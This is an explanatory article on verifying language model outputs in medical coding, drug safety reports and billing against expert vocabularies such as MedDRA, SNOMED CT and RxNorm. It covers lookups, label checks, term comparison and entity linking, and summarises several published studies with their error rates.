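# Checking language model outputs against expert vocabularies and knowledge bases

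## What expert vocabularies are and what they can check

A controlled vocabulary is a field's list of approved terms or codes, maintained by an organisation that decides what to add and remove. Medicine has many such lists, for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and side effects. Law has statute books and volumes of reported cases, which lawyers cite in fixed forms. Hospitals, companies and regulators built the medical lists so that people in different places would record the same thing in the same way. Language models, which learn from large bodies of text to produce new text, now draft medical and legal documents, and software can compare a draft with the relevant list and flag whatever does not match. Such software is an external verifier, meaning a check that relies on a source outside the model. It is meant to catch hallucinations, which are content that is false or has no basis in the model's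 source material.

Suppose a model summarises a doctor's letter for a drug safety report. The letter records that a patient took naproxen 250 mg tablets for back pain and felt queasy. The model writes:

> The patient took naproxen 250 mg tablets (RxNorm 141962), which the US label recommends for stomach ulcers, and developed nausea (MedDRA 10999999) and palpitations.

RxNorm is a list of American drug names, and MedDRA is a list of medical terms for reporting side effects. The sentence reads well but contains five errors, each of which concerns a different question.

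1. Does the term or code exist? MedDRA code 10999999 is an invention, and a lookup finds nothing.
2. Does the code match its label? RxNorm 141962 is a real code, but in the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* it stands for azithromycin 250 mg capsules, an antibiotic. The code for the naproxen tablet is 198013.
3. Does the term agree with the source document? "Palpitations" is a proper MedDRA term, which TGA, the Australian drug regulator, lists among the cardiac disorders. The doctor's letter has no palpitations in it.
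4. Does the stated relation hold? Naproxen does not treat stomach ulcers. It belongs to a class of painkillers that can cause them.
5. Does the cited authority support the statement? The label exists, but it warns of ulcers and does not recommend the drug for them.

A vocabulary alone is enough to check whether a code exists and what it means. Comparing the summary with the letter also requires the letter and a way to recognise that "queasy" and "nausea" are the same complaint. Checking the ulcer claim requires a store of medical facts, and checking the citation of the label requires the label's text and a judgement of what it supports.

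Looking up terms in a vocabulary does not catch every error. In *MedCT* (2025), Chen, Huang and colleagues had language models write discharge summaries and reported made-up procedures and medications. Their example of a made-up medication is cefuroxime, a real and common antibiotic. It would have passed a search of a drug list, so the error can be found only by comparing the summary with the patient's record.

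### How MedDRA and SNOMED CT work

Before the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) existed, most European organisations coded side effects with a World Health Organization list, American ones used a list called COSTART, and Japan had its own. Converting data between these lists risked delay, loss and distortion, according to the MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common technical rules, took up the problem in 1994 and owns the resulting terminology.

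The Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO) maintains MedDRA for the ICH. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) explains that users can request new or changed terms. The MSSO's medical officers and an international panel review each request, and approved changes appear in one of two yearly releases. American, European and Japanese regulators have adopted MedDRA as a standard.

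MedDRA has five levels. Oracle's software manual page *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* traces the word "queasy" through them. The coder assigns it to the preferred term "Nausea", which falls under the high level term "Nausea and vomiting symptoms", the high level group term "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms" and the system organ class "Gastrointestinal disorders". The most detailed level, below the preferred terms, consists of lowest level terms, the wordings that people enter.

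A preferred term names a single medical concept, and each lowest level term belongs to exactly one preferred term. Some lowest level terms are synonyms, such as "Joint inflammation" under Arthritis. Others are more specific than their preferred term. "Bruising of face" and "Bruising of leg" both sit under Contusion, and "Bilateral otitis externa", an inflammation of both outer ears, sits under Otitis externa. If a model changes a bruise on the leg to a bruise on the face, software that compares only preferred terms will find Contusion in both documents and report that they agree.

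The codes are eight-digit numbers with no internal meaning. The MSSO numbered the original terms alphabetically from 10000001 and gives each new term the next number in sequence. A mistake therefore can't be detected from the digits alone, and because the numbers are so close together, an error in one of the last digits can easily produce another valid code. Software that checks only whether a code exists will miss such an error, so it also has to check that the label matches the code.

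A checker that uses MedDRA also has to read each term's status flag. The MSSO keeps vague, outdated and misspelled terms in the files so that old records remain readable, but marks them "non-current" to show that coders should no longer use them. For example, "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea" describes three complaints but is still in the files as a non-current lowest level term under Vomiting.

Much of an ordinary safety report lies outside MedDRA, which excludes patients' age and sex, laboratory values, words for how often a reaction occurs in a population, and nearly all words for severity. Checking a model's output against MedDRA therefore cannot catch a mild rash changed to a severe one, or a serum sodium of 141 changed to 114. MedDRA's upper levels are of limited help too. The 27 system organ classes group terms by body system, cause or purpose, and one preferred term may appear in several.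 The MSSO designed these groups for finding and counting reports, and says that MedDRA is not a taxonomy.

SNOMED CT, a general vocabulary for clinical records, has a stricter logical design. Its basic unit is the concept, a single clinical meaning with its own numeric identifier. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model*, each concept has one unambiguous, fully specified name per language or dialect, and usually several synonyms. Two concepts may share a synonym, so a phrase in a model's answer does not always identify a concept, but the numeric identifier does.

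Concepts are connected by relationships, the most common of which is "is a", which makes one concept a subtype of another. In SNOMED International's illustration, concept 788951001, "Hemorrhage of digestive system", has two parents, "Bleeding" and "Disorder of digestive system". Software can follow these links upwards to establish that a patient with this diagnosis has had a bleed, even if the word "bleeding" isn't in the record. Other relationships describe a concept's characteristics. For example, "Abscess of heart" has the finding site "heart structure" and the associated morphology "abscess".

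SNOMED CT expresses these definitions in a formal logic, and a program called a classifier derives further relations from them, as SNOMED International's *High Level Logical Model of SNOMED CT* explains. For example, "acute disease" is defined as a disease whose clinical course is of sudden onset or short duration. The classifier makes any concept defined as a disease with such a course a subtype of acute disease, whether or not anyone placed it there by hand. The classifier can use only what the definitions state. It cannot distinguish "disease" from "drug action" because both have the same formal description, which is that they are clinical findings.

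### Other vocabularies and legal citations

According to CDC, American healthcare providers record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, which CDC's National Center for Health Statistics adapts from a World Health Organization classification. Its codes are short. For example, C78.31 means a secondary cancer of the larynx. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* reports it as one of 190 new codes from October 2026.

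RxNorm brings together drug names from more than a dozen sources. The National Library of Medicine, which produces it, groups entries such as "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET" under one concept and one standard name, "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet".

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links whole vocabularies to one another, including the four above. Its May 2026 release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18 million names from 195 source vocabularies, according to the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

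A legal citation resembles a code, though no single body issues all citations. For example, "347 U.S. 483" refers to volume 347, page 483 of the US Supreme Court's official reports, where *Brown v. Board of Education* begins. Software can confirm that the case begins there far more easily than it can confirm that the case supports a lawyer's argument.

### What a list, an ontology and a knowledge graph can refute

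A plain list that pairs codes with names can settle whether a code exists and what it means, because the list itself defines both. For example, a number that the MSSO has never issued is not a MedDRA code. But a name's absence from the list doesn't show that a disease or drug doesn't exist, since a new illness is real before any committee has given it a term.

An ontology is a vocabulary that also defines formal relations between its concepts. Software can use an ontology's rules to reject statements that break them. In SNOMED CT, each characteristic has a domain, the concepts that may have it, and a range, the values it may take. The characteristic "causative agent" may belong to a disorder but not to a body structure, so software can reject a record that gives the heart itself a causative agent without any information about the patient. These rules catch category errors, but a false statement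 can still satisfy them. The statement that naproxen causes measles would pass, because a disorder may have a substance as its causative agent.

A knowledge graph stores facts in the form subject, relation, object. An example from RxNorm is "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet, has_dose_form, Oral Tablet". Software extracts individual factual statements, called claims, from a longer answer and looks for an entry that confirms each one. A missing entry is not enough to refute a claim, because the claim may be true but unrecorded. For example, according to the National Library of Medicine, a name's absence from RxNorm means only that no source supplied it.

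Software can still refute a claim that is missing from the graph under a few conditions. Some relations allow only one value. The naproxen tablet has one dose form, so a claim that the same product is an oral solution must be wrong. Sometimes the graph holds an opposing fact. An entry saying that doctors should not give aspirin to patients with Reye's syndrome contradicts a claim that aspirin treats it, provided that a programmer has added the rule that the two relations exclude each other. The maintainers may also vouch that the graph is complete for one relation, in which case a missing entry means the claim is false. If none of these conditions holds, the software should report that it cannot check the claim. For example, a graph that lists stomach ulcers as a reason to avoid naproxen can refute the invented claim that naproxen treats them, but a graph with no entry for the pair cannot.

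The three categories overlap in practice. RxNorm is a list of codes, a hierarchy and a set of stored relations, and *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models* (Chang and Sung, 2024) uses "ontology" and "knowledge graph" for the same biomedical resources. Large collections can also be inconsistent. When two of the UMLS's source vocabularies disagree about how two concepts relate, the UMLS keeps both versions, as the National Library of Medicine explained in documentation archived in 2009. A developer who queries the whole collection may find support for both a claim and its opposite, and has to decide which source to trust.

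### Why use a fixed list as the verifier

The main advantage of an expert vocabulary is that it is independent of the model being checked. Nothing a model writes can alter the MSSO's files, and the people who compiled them did not start from the model's answer. Lookups are also repeatable, since the same code always gives the same result in the same release. The user needs to record the release because vocabularies change. SNOMED CT, for example, has a new edition every month.

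Codes are easy to look up. RxNorm's files are plain text tables, and one database query returns a code's meaning. MedDRA is free for regulators, academics and healthcare providers, while companies pay a fee that rises with their revenue.

A reviewer can also open the row behind a verdict and see why the software reached it. A language model has no comparable record, because its factual knowledge is implicit in a great many numerical parameters. Chang and Sung point out that this makes the knowledge hard to verify or correct.

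Only the lookup is independent. Before the lookup, a word such as "queasy" has to be matched to the concept Nausea. Another language model often does this step, called entity linking, and it can make mistakes.

A common alternative is to have a second language model judge the first one's answer. The second model can assess claims that no list contains, and it handles unusual wording well. However, two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, and the verdict may change when someone rephrases the question. Someone also has to check the reasons the second model gives. For a narrow question, such as whether RxNorm 141962 means naproxen, the RxNorm table already has the answer, so there is little point in asking a model.

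### False alarms, misses and abstentions

A check can return one of three verdicts: "right", "wrong" or "cannot be checked", which is an abstention. The output being checked may in fact be right or wrong, so there are six possible outcomes.

| | Verdict: right | Verdict: wrong | Verdict: cannot be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is correct | Correct pass | False alarm | Abstention |
| The output is wrong | Miss | Correct flag | Abstention |

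A false alarm is a correct output that the check flags as wrong, and a miss is a wrong output that it lets through. A miss can happen even when the software works correctly. If a developer checks only whether terms exist, the erroneous mention of palpitations in the naproxen report will pass, because "palpitations" is a term in the vocabulary.

Accidental matches can cause false alarms or misses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a search tool that finds MedDRA terms in drug labels. According to its *Rules for MedDRA Terms Search and MedDRA Report*, the FDA removed non-current terms such as "High", "Hot" and "Cap" because they brought up side effects that were not there. It accepts "ALL", an abbreviation for a form of leukaemia, only in capitals. Software that checks a model's summary of a doctor's letter can make the same mistakes. If it takes the word "hot" in the summary for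 a reaction and cannot find it in the letter, it raises a false alarm. It misses a leukaemia that the model invented if it takes the word "all" in the letter for the disease.

Even a proper match to a vocabulary term may not show that the output is correct. The FDA cautions that a MedDRA term in a label may name the illness the drug treats, or another illness the patient has, rather than a side effect. Software that looks only for the term would accept a report that wrongly lists the patient's original illness as a side effect.

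An evaluation should also count abstentions, because a check that abstains on everything never raises a false alarm or passes an error. How often a check must abstain depends largely on coverage, the share of the terms or claims being checked that the vocabulary or knowledge graph contains.

How useful the alarms are also depends on how often the model errs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 codes, 50 of them wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong codes and 2% of the correct ones. It raises 64 alarms, of which 45 are justified. If a better model gets only 10 of the 1,000 codes wrong, the same check, with the same accuracy, raises about 29 alarms, of which 9 are justified and more than two thirds are false.

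## Looking up codes and comparing terms with the source

A lookup takes a code from a model's output and searches for it in the vocabulary's files. The software goes through four steps.

1. Extract the code. Codes have fixed shapes. A MedDRA code has eight digits, and a code from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes and their products do, is "GO:" followed by seven digits. A search for the shape alone may also pick up a batch number, so it is safer to have the model write each code in a field of its own.
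2. Search for the code in the vocabulary. If there is no entry, the model has invented or mistyped the code, or the code is newer than the copy of the vocabulary on the computer.
3. Read the entry's status. The term may be out of use, like MedDRA's non-current terms.
4. Compare the entry's label with the label that the model wrote.

### Asking for the code and the label together

The program linkml-term-validator carries out most of these steps. It comes from LinkML, a project that makes tools for describing and checking structured data. LinkML's *Anti-Hallucination Guardrails* illustrates the program with the gene BRCA1. Suppose a model has to state what the gene does and writes only GO:0005515. The code exists, so the search succeeds, but nothing in the output shows whether the code refers to the intended function. If the model must also give the label and writes "DNA binding", the program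 reports a mismatch, because the ontology's label for GO:0005515 is "protein binding". An invented code such as GO:9999999 fails at the search, because the ontology has no such entry.

The program also tests whether a term is of the right kind for its field. In LinkML's example, the field accepts only biological processes, which are the terms below GO:0008150 in the hierarchy. Protein binding belongs to a separate branch of the Gene Ontology, molecular function, so it would fail even with the correct label. The same test would stop a model from entering a drug code as a diagnosis. LinkML does not list a test for whether a term is current, and a developer who works with MedDRA would need to add one, because a non-current term keeps its code and label and so passes the other tests.

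LinkML argues that a model is much less likely to get two linked facts right by luck than to produce one plausible code. It gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a wrong code would pass only if the model also made a matching mistake in the label.

Comparing labels exactly causes some false alarms. A model that writes "heart attack" next to the code for "Myocardial infarction" is right, but the check flags it because the official label is different. Accepting the vocabulary's synonyms removes many of these alarms, but unlisted wordings have to be matched by meaning instead of spelling.

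The check misses an error when the code and label match but are both wrong for the patient. For example, it would accept "RxNorm 141962, azithromycin 250 mg capsule" in a report about someone who took naproxen.

### Invented codes and real codes with the wrong meaning

Checking whether a code exists catches codes that a model has invented but misses real codes for something else. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error in late 2023 versions of four models. They took every distinct billing code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year, more than 27,000, gave each model the official description and asked for the code. The table below shows the results for the 15,950 codes from ICD-10-CM, the American list of diagnoses. The last three columns break down each model's wrong answers.

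| Model | Exact matches | Code does not exist | Code exists but is too vague for billing | Code exists and is billable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 18.5% | 12.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.2% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 4.8% | 37.4% | 12.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.5% | 30.3% | 35.1% | 34.6% |

GPT-4 got 10,492 codes wrong. A search of the vocabulary would have caught about 1,940 of them, and a search of the official billing list about 1,330 more. Neither search would have caught the remaining 7,200 or so, which were billable codes with some other meaning. In ICD-9-CM, the older list of diagnoses, only 2.9% of GPT-4's wrong codes were made up, so checking whether codes exist would have caught an even smaller share of the errors.

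The wrong codes were often close to the right ones. ICD codes become more specific from left to right, and for every model except Llama 2 the errors most often began after the third character. A model that gets the general category right but the details wrong will often produce a real neighbouring code.

A label check would have caught far more errors. Each model was given the official description, so a program could have compared it with the official label of the code the model returned. The comparison would also have flagged a few codes that a doctor might accept. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes, weighted toward common codes. Of GPT-4's 46 wrong answers in this sample, they judged about five equivalent in meaning to the right code and six correct but too general.

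GPT-4 also did much better on this sample, with 75.5% exact matches. Soroush and colleagues think common codes appear more often in the training data. An evaluation that counts every code once therefore underestimates how well a model would do on ordinary records, while an evaluation on ordinary records hides how badly the model handles rare diagnoses.

Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, ran the test in the other direction, giving models a code and asking for its label. The models generally did badly, though GPT-4, the largest, did best. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), summarizing the study in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, report that the models also could not tell real codes from fake ones. A model with this weakness can't check whether its own codes are real.

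### What changed when models could choose from a list

Both 2024 studies asked models to recall codes from memory. De Almeida and colleagues instead gave 33 models a list of candidates. They used ICPC-2, a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories, and 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a coding search engine. For each expression, the search engine found the closest entries in a thesaurus of 73,563 terms. The model received 10 to 200 of these results and had to choose one code, or return an empty answer if none fitted.

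The researchers scored the models with the F1-score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of relevant codes the model chose, FP the number of wrong codes, and FN the number of times it gave no answer although a relevant code was on the list. GPT-4o scored 0.43 without the search results and between about 0.70 and 0.74 with them. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.87. But a program that always took the first search result, without a language model, scored 0.80, so most of the improvement came from the search engine.

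Most of the models nearly stopped producing invented codes. De Almeida and colleagues suspect this was because the prompt included search results, though they did not test it. The explanation is plausible because a model can copy a code from the results instead of recalling it.

The models still chose valid codes with too much confidence. For 16% of the expressions, none of the first ten search results was relevant, and the right response was an empty answer. The models seldom gave one, and some chose a code even for an unintelligible expression. The researchers sorted the wrong choices by cause:

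- In 49% of them, a relevant code was on the list but the model picked another.
- In 35%, the expression was too vague to have any relevant code.
- In 16%, a relevant code existed but the search engine had not found it.

So the model should have abstained in about half of the cases where it chose wrongly. Lookup would not have caught any of these errors if the codes were valid. A label check would hardly help either, because a model can copy both the code and its label from the search results. As search leads models to invent fewer codes, most of the remaining errors are ones that lookup cannot detect.

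Chest pain is hard to code because ICPC-2 has four codes for it, covering pain related to the heart, pain from the muscles, pain from the airways, and pain of unspecified origin. All four exist and have correct labels, and only the patient's record can show which one applies. The benchmark's answers were also sometimes doubtful. For "uso de droga", or drug use, the human coders had accepted only one code, but one model's written reasoning covered both recreational use and substance abuse, and the researchers concluded that the coders had made a mistake.

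### Fixed rules, quoted evidence and refusal to decide

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a doctor's bill follows the fee schedule and whether the notes in the patient's record support each item billed. Fixed rules handle everything that depends only on codes, numbers and dates, and a language model reads the notes.

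The rules first select the release of the fee schedule that was valid on the day of treatment. They then check that each code appears in that release, that its total quantity is within the permitted maximum, and that no two codes on the bill exclude each other, as a short consultation and a detailed one do. The date matters because the same bill can be valid in one year but not in another. In the test schedule, for example, the limit on blood samples rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025.

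The language model then judges, one item at a time, whether the notes support the item, contradict it or leave out information that the schedule requires. If it answers "supported" or "contradicted", it must quote the notes. If the program cannot find the exact quotation in the notes, it discards the judgement and records that it could not assess the item. It does the same if the model gives no usable answer. The program approves a bill only if all the rules pass and the notes support every item. Hölter and colleagues call this "fail-closed", after security systems that stay locked when something breaks.

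The test of the design used 36 short German cases, an invented schedule of 14 codes, and four models that hospitals could run on their own computers. For comparison, each model also decided the cases alone, given the notes, the bill and the whole schedule in one request.

| Model | Correct outcomes, full design | Correct outcomes, model alone | Wrongly approved, full design | Wrongly approved, model alone |
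|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Across the four models, the full design reached the correct outcome in 111 of 144 trials, compared with 118 for the models alone. It wrongly approved 6 bills instead of 16, but nearly all of that gain came from MedGemma, which approved far too much when used alone. The stronger models had little room to improve. The small schedule also helped the models used alone, because it fitted easily into a single request.

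The rules did prevent one kind of inconsistency. One bill contained the code "I1", which is not in the schedule. Qwen3 14B, used alone, flagged the item as having no applicable rule but still approved the bill. In the full design, a missing entry automatically rules out approval.

The requirement for exact quotations overturned 21 of about 630 judgements across two versions of the design, and 19 of those 21 had been correct. In one case, the notes explicitly recorded that the doctor had not carried out an examination listed on the bill. Gemma's output identified the contradiction but included no quotation, so the program left the bill undecided when it should have rejected it. An exact quotation also proves very little, because the program checks only that the words occur in the notes. An irrelevant sentence, or even a single letter, would pass.

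Giving the models the schedule's list of what the notes must record for each item, such as the length of an infusion, was simpler and helped more. The four models together recognised missing information in 44 of 56 judgements with the list and 29 without it. All these figures come from single runs on cases that a language model drafted and two of the researchers edited, so they show how the design behaves but are too few to rank the models.

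### Comparing the terms in two texts

Software has to compare a model's output with the source document to find terms that are valid but wrong for the patient. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes software that makes this comparison for reports of suspected side effects. The drug company GSK funded the work, and most of the researchers came from GSK or Harvard. *Scientific Reports* published the study in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*.

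GSK receives reports in many languages, and its safety staff need them in English to assess them. The researchers fine-tuned three models on about 131,000 of the company's reports, 58,855 of them in Japanese, paired with their existing English translations. They kept the best one, a multilingual model called mT5-XL. Its task was to turn a Japanese report, including fields such as the patient's age and the suspected drug, into an English account of the case.

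The researchers then selected 210 Japanese cases, split evenly among vaccines, general medicines and specialised products such as cancer drugs. Two bilingual experts first checked a contractor's English translations to establish a reliable version of each case. Other drug safety experts compared the model's English with that version. Two of them reviewed each case independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

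Hakim and colleagues report that mT5-XL made errors in drug names in 59% of the cases and in adverse events (unwanted occurrences after a treatment) in 66%. Their table lists slightly higher figures, 60% and 71%. It also lists wrong dates or times in 64% of the cases and wrong doses in 16%, and the reviewers judged only 35% clinically accurate. mT5-XL is old and small by present standards, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would err. But its many errors gave the researchers real examples on which to test a check.

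The check, a rule called MISMATCH, searches the source and the output for every term in two dictionaries, GSK's own list of drugs and MedDRA's roughly 28,000 preferred terms. It flags every term that appears in only one of the two texts. A term found only in the source suggests that the model omitted or mistranslated it, while one found only in the output suggests an invention or a mistranslation. The drug list links brand names to generic names, so a change from one to the other need not be flagged. If any term remains unmatched, the case leaves the normal process and goes to a person or another program for correction.

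For the naproxen report, the doctor's letter contains "naproxen" and "back pain", and the model's summary contains "naproxen", "nausea" and "palpitations". The rule would correctly flag "palpitations", which the model invented, and "back pain", which the model left out. It would wrongly flag "nausea", because the letter says "queasy", which is not a preferred term. It would also miss the claim about stomach ulcers, because MedDRA's preferred term is "Gastric ulcer".

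### What the MISMATCH test can support

The researchers tested MISMATCH on 20 of the 210 cases, chosen at random. They were most concerned about the model adding drug names that had no basis in the source. They call this a "never event", a hospital term for serious mistakes that should be entirely preventable. MISMATCH detected every such error in the sample.

Twenty cases cannot show that the rule never fails. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of invented names, which is likely to be smaller than 20, since about 60% of all cases had any kind of drug error and invented names were only one kind. If there were ten, a rule that misses 10% of invented names would still catch all ten about 35% of the time, and a rule that misses 25% would do so about 6% of the time. For the researchers to be 95% confident that the rule misses fewer than 1% of invented names, it would have to catch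 299 in a row.

The way the rule works gives a stronger reason to trust it, within limits. MISMATCH will always flag an invented name if the name is in the dictionary, the model spells it as the dictionary does, and the source does not mention the drug. It is unclear how often those conditions hold. They fail when a model makes up a drug that does not exist, because the name is in no dictionary and the search does not find it in the output. The rule would flag the error only if the made-up name had replaced a real drug from the source, which would then have no match.

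The rule can miss misspellings in a similar way. If the source names a drug and the model misspells it everywhere, the rule flags it because the search finds the drug in the source but not in the output. But if the model spells the name correctly even once, that mention matches the source and the rule misses the misspelled ones. Hakim and colleagues found errors of this kind in their sample that MISMATCH had not caught.

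The rule was much less useful for adverse events. The researchers also ran it on the contractor's translations and expected almost no unmatched terms, since people had written the English, but a large share of the adverse events went unmatched in many of the cases. They suggest that adverse event names contain more ordinary words than drug names, so a translator can express them in more ways. The translations were also imperfect, and the bilingual experts found only 29 of the 210 free of omissions and additions. But if a rule stops a large share of acceptable human translations, staff will have to review most cases anyway.

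The 20-case test counted only how many known errors MISMATCH caught, so it does not show how often the rule raises false alarms about drugs. A company would need that figure to work out how much checking work the rule saves.

Comparing sets of terms also ignores everything that connects them. If a patient took two drugs and the model attributes the reaction to the wrong one, both texts contain the same names and the rule detects no difference. It also fails to detect a changed date or dose, or "no fever" changed to "fever". The reviewers found many such errors, including wrong accounts of which other medicines the patient was taking.

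Hakim and colleagues hoped to use the model's uncertainty to find some of these errors. For each word or part of a word, they measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible choices. Contrary to what one would expect, the model was on average more uncertain in the cases that reviewers judged accurate. The researchers suggest that it was overconfident where it was most likely to be wrong.

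### Checking instructions against a drug catalogue

An instruction can use valid terms that appear in the source and still make no sense for a particular drug. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that checks for this and was tested at Amazon Pharmacy. MEDIC turns a doctor's shorthand into directions for the patient, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A technician can accept or change the suggestion, and a pharmacist then reviews it.

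The researchers first built a catalogue from RxNorm, the FDA's public drug data and Amazon's own records. It covers about 99% of the medicines the pharmacy sells and lists each product's ingredients, strength and form, and often the verb and route that belong in its directions. MEDIC uses fixed rules to expand abbreviations and standardise the text. A small language model then picks out the parts of the instruction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Finally, MEDIC fills gaps from the catalogue, assembles the direction and applies its safety rules.

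One of these rules compares every extracted part with the catalogue and stops MEDIC if they conflict. If the language model extracts "apply" and the product is a tablet that patients should "take", MEDIC makes no suggestion and leaves the direction to the technician. The catalogue does not depend on the prescription, so this rule can also expose a doctor's mistake. MISMATCH could not do that, because the mistake would appear in both texts. Other rules stop MEDIC when, for example, the frequency is missing or there are two different doses.

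The safety rules blocked about 20% of MEDIC's suggestions (Amazon rounded the figure for confidentiality). The researchers compared MEDIC with another language model, which they had trained on 1.5 million pairs of prescriptions and finished directions. Reviewers checked 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that a pharmacist would have had to send back. The other model made 1.51 times as many as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many on the prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because its safety rules blocked suggestions in difficult cases, which the other model answered with unwarranted confidence.

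In live use, Pais and colleagues recorded 33% fewer near-misses than with the pharmacy's previous software. A near-miss is an error in directions that a pharmacist caught before the medicine reached the patient. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the pharmacy may account for some of the difference. The figure also reflects the whole system, not just the catalogue check.

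MEDIC also compares what a technician typed with what the doctor wrote. It extracts the parts of each set of directions and flags any that differ in meaning. This matters for drugs such as methotrexate, where typing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" can kill the patient. Both phrases are valid, so only comparing the two frequencies reveals the error.

This function flagged 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had sent back. Every direction in that test contained an error, so the test could not measure false alarms, and the researchers report that performance differed in live use. The function was weakest on wrong verbs and wrong dose forms, mainly because the catalogue lacked that information for some drugs.

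## Matching free text to the right term

MISMATCH compares spellings, so it would wrongly flag "nausea" in the naproxen report because the doctor wrote "queasy". Entity linking prevents this by matching both words to the concept Nausea. Every check of free text depends on entity linking, because a comparison with a source document or a search of a knowledge graph can only use the concepts that the linking software, or linker, supplies.

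### From a phrase to a concept

Suppose the doctor's letter contains the sentence "She felt queasy after the second dose but had no fever." A typical linker processes it in four stages.

1. Find the mentions, which are the stretches of text that name something in the vocabulary. Here they are "queasy" and "fever".
2. Retrieve candidates. A large vocabulary has too many concepts to examine closely, so the software first draws up a short list, often of ten. For "queasy" the list might include Nausea, Vomiting and Dizziness.
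3. Rank the candidates, ideally with the help of the surrounding text.
4. Accept the best candidate, or abstain if none fits well enough.

A later stage cannot recover what an earlier one missed, so if Nausea is not on the short list, the ranking stage cannot choose it. Songsiritat (2026) separately measured the stages of *SNO-PI*, which links hospital discharge notes to SNOMED CT. The system found the exact boundaries of about 94% of the mentions that clinicians had marked. Its list of ten candidates contained the right concept about 97% of the time if that concept had appeared in the training notes, but only 77% if it had not. Performance on unseen concepts matters because the public training notes cover only about 3% of the 219,000 concepts that a linker may have to choose from.

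SNO-PI can also abstain. It adds the option "none" to the ten candidates and accepts a concept only if that concept beats "none" and has a probability of at least 0.5. During training, the program minimises the following quantity for each mention whose right concept is y:

−log p(y) − λ log(p(y) + p(none))

Here p is the probability that the program gives to an option, and λ is a fixed weight. The first term rewards the right concept. The second grows only when the program gives probability to wrong concepts, so training penalizes a wrong link more than an answer of "none". In tests, the program rejected about 92% of the candidate phrases that the clinicians had left unlinked.

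Some evaluations do not test abstention. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* describes a test on intensive care notes that left out every mention without a concept identifier, about 30% of the dataset. Such a test would not penalize a linker that always gives an answer, even though in real use that linker would attach a wrong concept to each of those mentions.

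### Exact matching, embeddings and language models

The simplest way to link text to a vocabulary is to search it for the vocabulary's names and synonyms. Exact matching is fast and repeatable, and a reviewer can see at once why a phrase matched. But it misses wordings that the vocabulary does not list, which people often use. *CTG-DB* (2026) describes an attempt to map the names of medical conditions in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, to MedDRA. Only 10.5% of the distinct names matched a term exactly. Approximate matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling, found a term for another 43.8%, leaving nearly half unmatched.

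In *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap. Only 15.1% of 54,986 real searches in an online SNOMED CT browser matched the wording of a term. The share could well be higher in clinical text, because people may type fragments into a search box that they would not write in a letter.

Exact matching also goes wrong when one name has several meanings. *SynCABEL* (Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "discharge", which can mean release from hospital or a bodily secretion. Another is "AS", which can stand for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine.

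Embeddings help match wordings that the vocabulary doesn't list. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A trained model computes it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The linker computes the embedding of every term in advance. It then computes one for the phrase and retrieves the terms whose embeddings are closest, usually by cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

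SapBERT is a widely used model of this kind. Its developers took a language model trained on biomedical papers and trained it further on synonyms from the UMLS, so that different names for one concept would have similar embeddings. It can therefore match names that have no letters in common.

However, SapBERT embeds a phrase without the text around it. "AS" has the same embedding in a letter from a heart clinic as in one from a spine clinic, so SapBERT retrieves the same candidates for both. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can show that two phrases are close in meaning but not which is broader.

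The lack of direction matters when the vocabulary has no equivalent of the phrase and the best answer is a broader concept. Dilworth and colleagues collected 100 such phrases from medical questions. One was "cold-induced tingling in fingers", for which the closest broader concept in SNOMED CT is "Paresthesia of finger", meaning tingling or numbness there. SapBERT ranked the closest broader concept first for 9 of the 100 phrases and among the first five for 20. BM25, a standard search method that scores terms by the words they share with the phrase, ranked it first for 5 and among the first five for 7.

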